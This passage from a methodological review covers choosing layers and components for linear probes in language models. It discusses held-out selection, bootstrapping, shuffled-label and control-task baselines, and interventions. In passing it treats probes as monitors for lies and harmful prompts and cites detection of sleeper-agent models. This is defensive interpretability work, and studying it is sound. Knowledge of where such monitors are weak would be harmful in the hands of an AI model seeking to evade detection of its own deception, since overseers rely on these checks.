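The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026), which is about representations of a model's possible future outputs, gives this reason for fixing the layer before using the test set. It also shows the full curve of scores across layers. The selected layer in a Qwen model was 19, but layers 16 to 23 all scored well, so reporting only layer 19 would make the choice seem more exact than it is.

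Testing the chosen layer on separate data corrects its reported score but doesn't make the choice more reliable. To check how reliable the choice is, a developer can resample the validation examples with replacement several hundred times and pick the best layer each time. If the best layer varies between 14 and 22, a layer near the middle of that range is a safer choice than the one picked originally.

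Neither step helps if every example is of the same kind, as in the sweep that selected layer 4 for the instruction probe. The loss from that choice was over six times the bound for 100 examples per class, and more data of the same kind would not have prevented it.

One answer is to choose the layer on other types of data than the type of interest. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) describes a procedure for hallucinations that uses six question-answering datasets. To choose a layer for one of them, it takes the other five, fits a direction on 70% of each and scores it on the remaining 30%. The chosen layer is the one with the highest average:

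layer = the j that maximises (1/S) Σₛ AUROC(s, j)

S is the number of source datasets, here five. The choice of layer doesn't use the target dataset, so the score on that dataset is fair.

However, each direction is fitted and scored on the same dataset, so the rule favors layers where each type of error is easy to detect separately. A monitor for unknown lies needs a direction that also works on datasets it wasn't fitted on. Suppose layer A averages 0.99 within each dataset but 0.60 when a probe trained on four is tested on the fifth, while layer B averages 0.95 and 0.90 on the same two tests. The formula selects A. Holding out each source dataset in turn and scoring on it would select B. This takes little extra compute, because the hidden states can be reused and only the probes need retraining.

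### Random labels and control tasks

Scores on held-out examples don't reward a probe for fitting its training data by accident, but they still need a baseline.

One baseline comes from shuffling the labels and repeating the entire sweep, including the choice of the best layer. The true AUROC is then 0.5 at every layer. With 100 test examples in each class, the standard error of each layer's AUROC is 0.041, so the best of 32 independent layers would still average about 0.58. A best score of 0.58 with the real labels would therefore be no better than chance. The shuffled sweep uses the real hidden states, so it accounts for the correlation between layers without a separate estimate.

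A control task can reveal a probe that recognises words instead of intentions, which shuffling can't do. It replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that still depend on the text. For instance, a researcher can flip a coin once for each word in the vocabulary and label every prompt by the result for its last word. A probe can only do well on such labels by identifying the word. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control is called selectivity.

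Control tasks should matter most for early layers, where Rizwan and colleagues found individual words easiest to recover. If a harm probe at layer 3 scores 0.95 and a control probe scores 0.93, the harm probe may be relying on vocabulary. If the scores at layer 15 are 0.95 and 0.65, that explanation is less likely. The control doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as the denials in the dataset on hazardous knowledge. Testing for those requires separate matched examples.

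Random directions are a weaker control. They can be hard to beat in detection, where the best of 1,000 reached 0.953 on the sleeper agents, but they are very easy to beat in interventions. Henry found that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between classes by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with any given concept, so removing it changes almost nothing.

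### Interventions

Interventions test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Marks and Tegmark did this by swapping and adding activations. But interventions can also mislead. Henry points out that removing the difference between two class averages and then measuring the distance between them is partly circular, because at the layer of the intervention the distance falls to zero by construction. Only the effect on later layers is informative.

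Measuring the model's output avoids the circularity. In a pilot that Henry describes, removing a concept's direction affected next-token predictions more than removing a random direction in 27 of 28 models. But removing it at the peak layer had no clearly greater effect than removing it at a matched control layer. The pilot is therefore evidence that the directions matter to the model's output, but not that the peak layer is a better choice than the control.

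### Reading inside a layer

Layer sweeps usually compare hidden states, but a probe can also read a vector from inside a layer, and the choice of vector may matter more than depth. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at eight points in each layer of nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 24 text classification tasks in many languages and averaged activations over all non-special tokens.

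The best location was usually the input to the MLP, which is the residual stream after attention has added to it and the model has rescaled the result. At 60% of depth, this vector improved accuracy over the last hidden state by 2.4 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for the ordinary hidden state at the same depth. Always using this vector at that depth recovered 86% of the gain available from the best location in each model, while a full search over ordinary hidden states recovered 39%.

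Odonnat and colleagues chose both the component and the depth after seeing the test scores, and 60% is the average of the best depths in these same models, so the 86% is a somewhat optimistic estimate. The MLP's input probably didn't do better by chance, though, because it beat the ordinary hidden state at 60% of depth in all nine models.

The rescaling may explain part of the gain. It gives every token's vector a similar length, so a few long vectors can't dominate the average. A probe that reads only the last token would benefit less, and the study did not test one.

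A different component tends to work best in image models. In most combinations of image model and dataset, Odonnat and colleagues got the best results inside the MLP, just after its activation function. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), a study of one image transformer with 86 million parameters, reports that the activation inside the MLP was best when the test images differed greatly from the training images, and the output of attention was best when they differed little. A rule about which component to monitor may therefore transfer between kinds of model no better than a rule about depth.

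The evidence for harmful prompts is much weaker. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Cappelli recommends reading the MLP's output instead of the residual stream, and reports two to six times better separation in several models. The code in the post uses eight harmful and eight harmless questions. It measures separation as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two class averages, which is a poor predictor of how well a probe would perform.

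For example, class averages of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, so the measure is 1. Adding (0, 0, 5) to every state in both classes lowers the measure to 1 − 25/26, or about 0.04, but a linear probe with weights (1, −1, 0) gives the same scores as before. The residual stream might carry a component like this that is common to all prompts, which could entirely explain the lower separation Cappelli found there. Comparing the AUROC of probes at both points on held-out prompts would show whether the MLP's output is really better, and a single forward pass provides both vectors.
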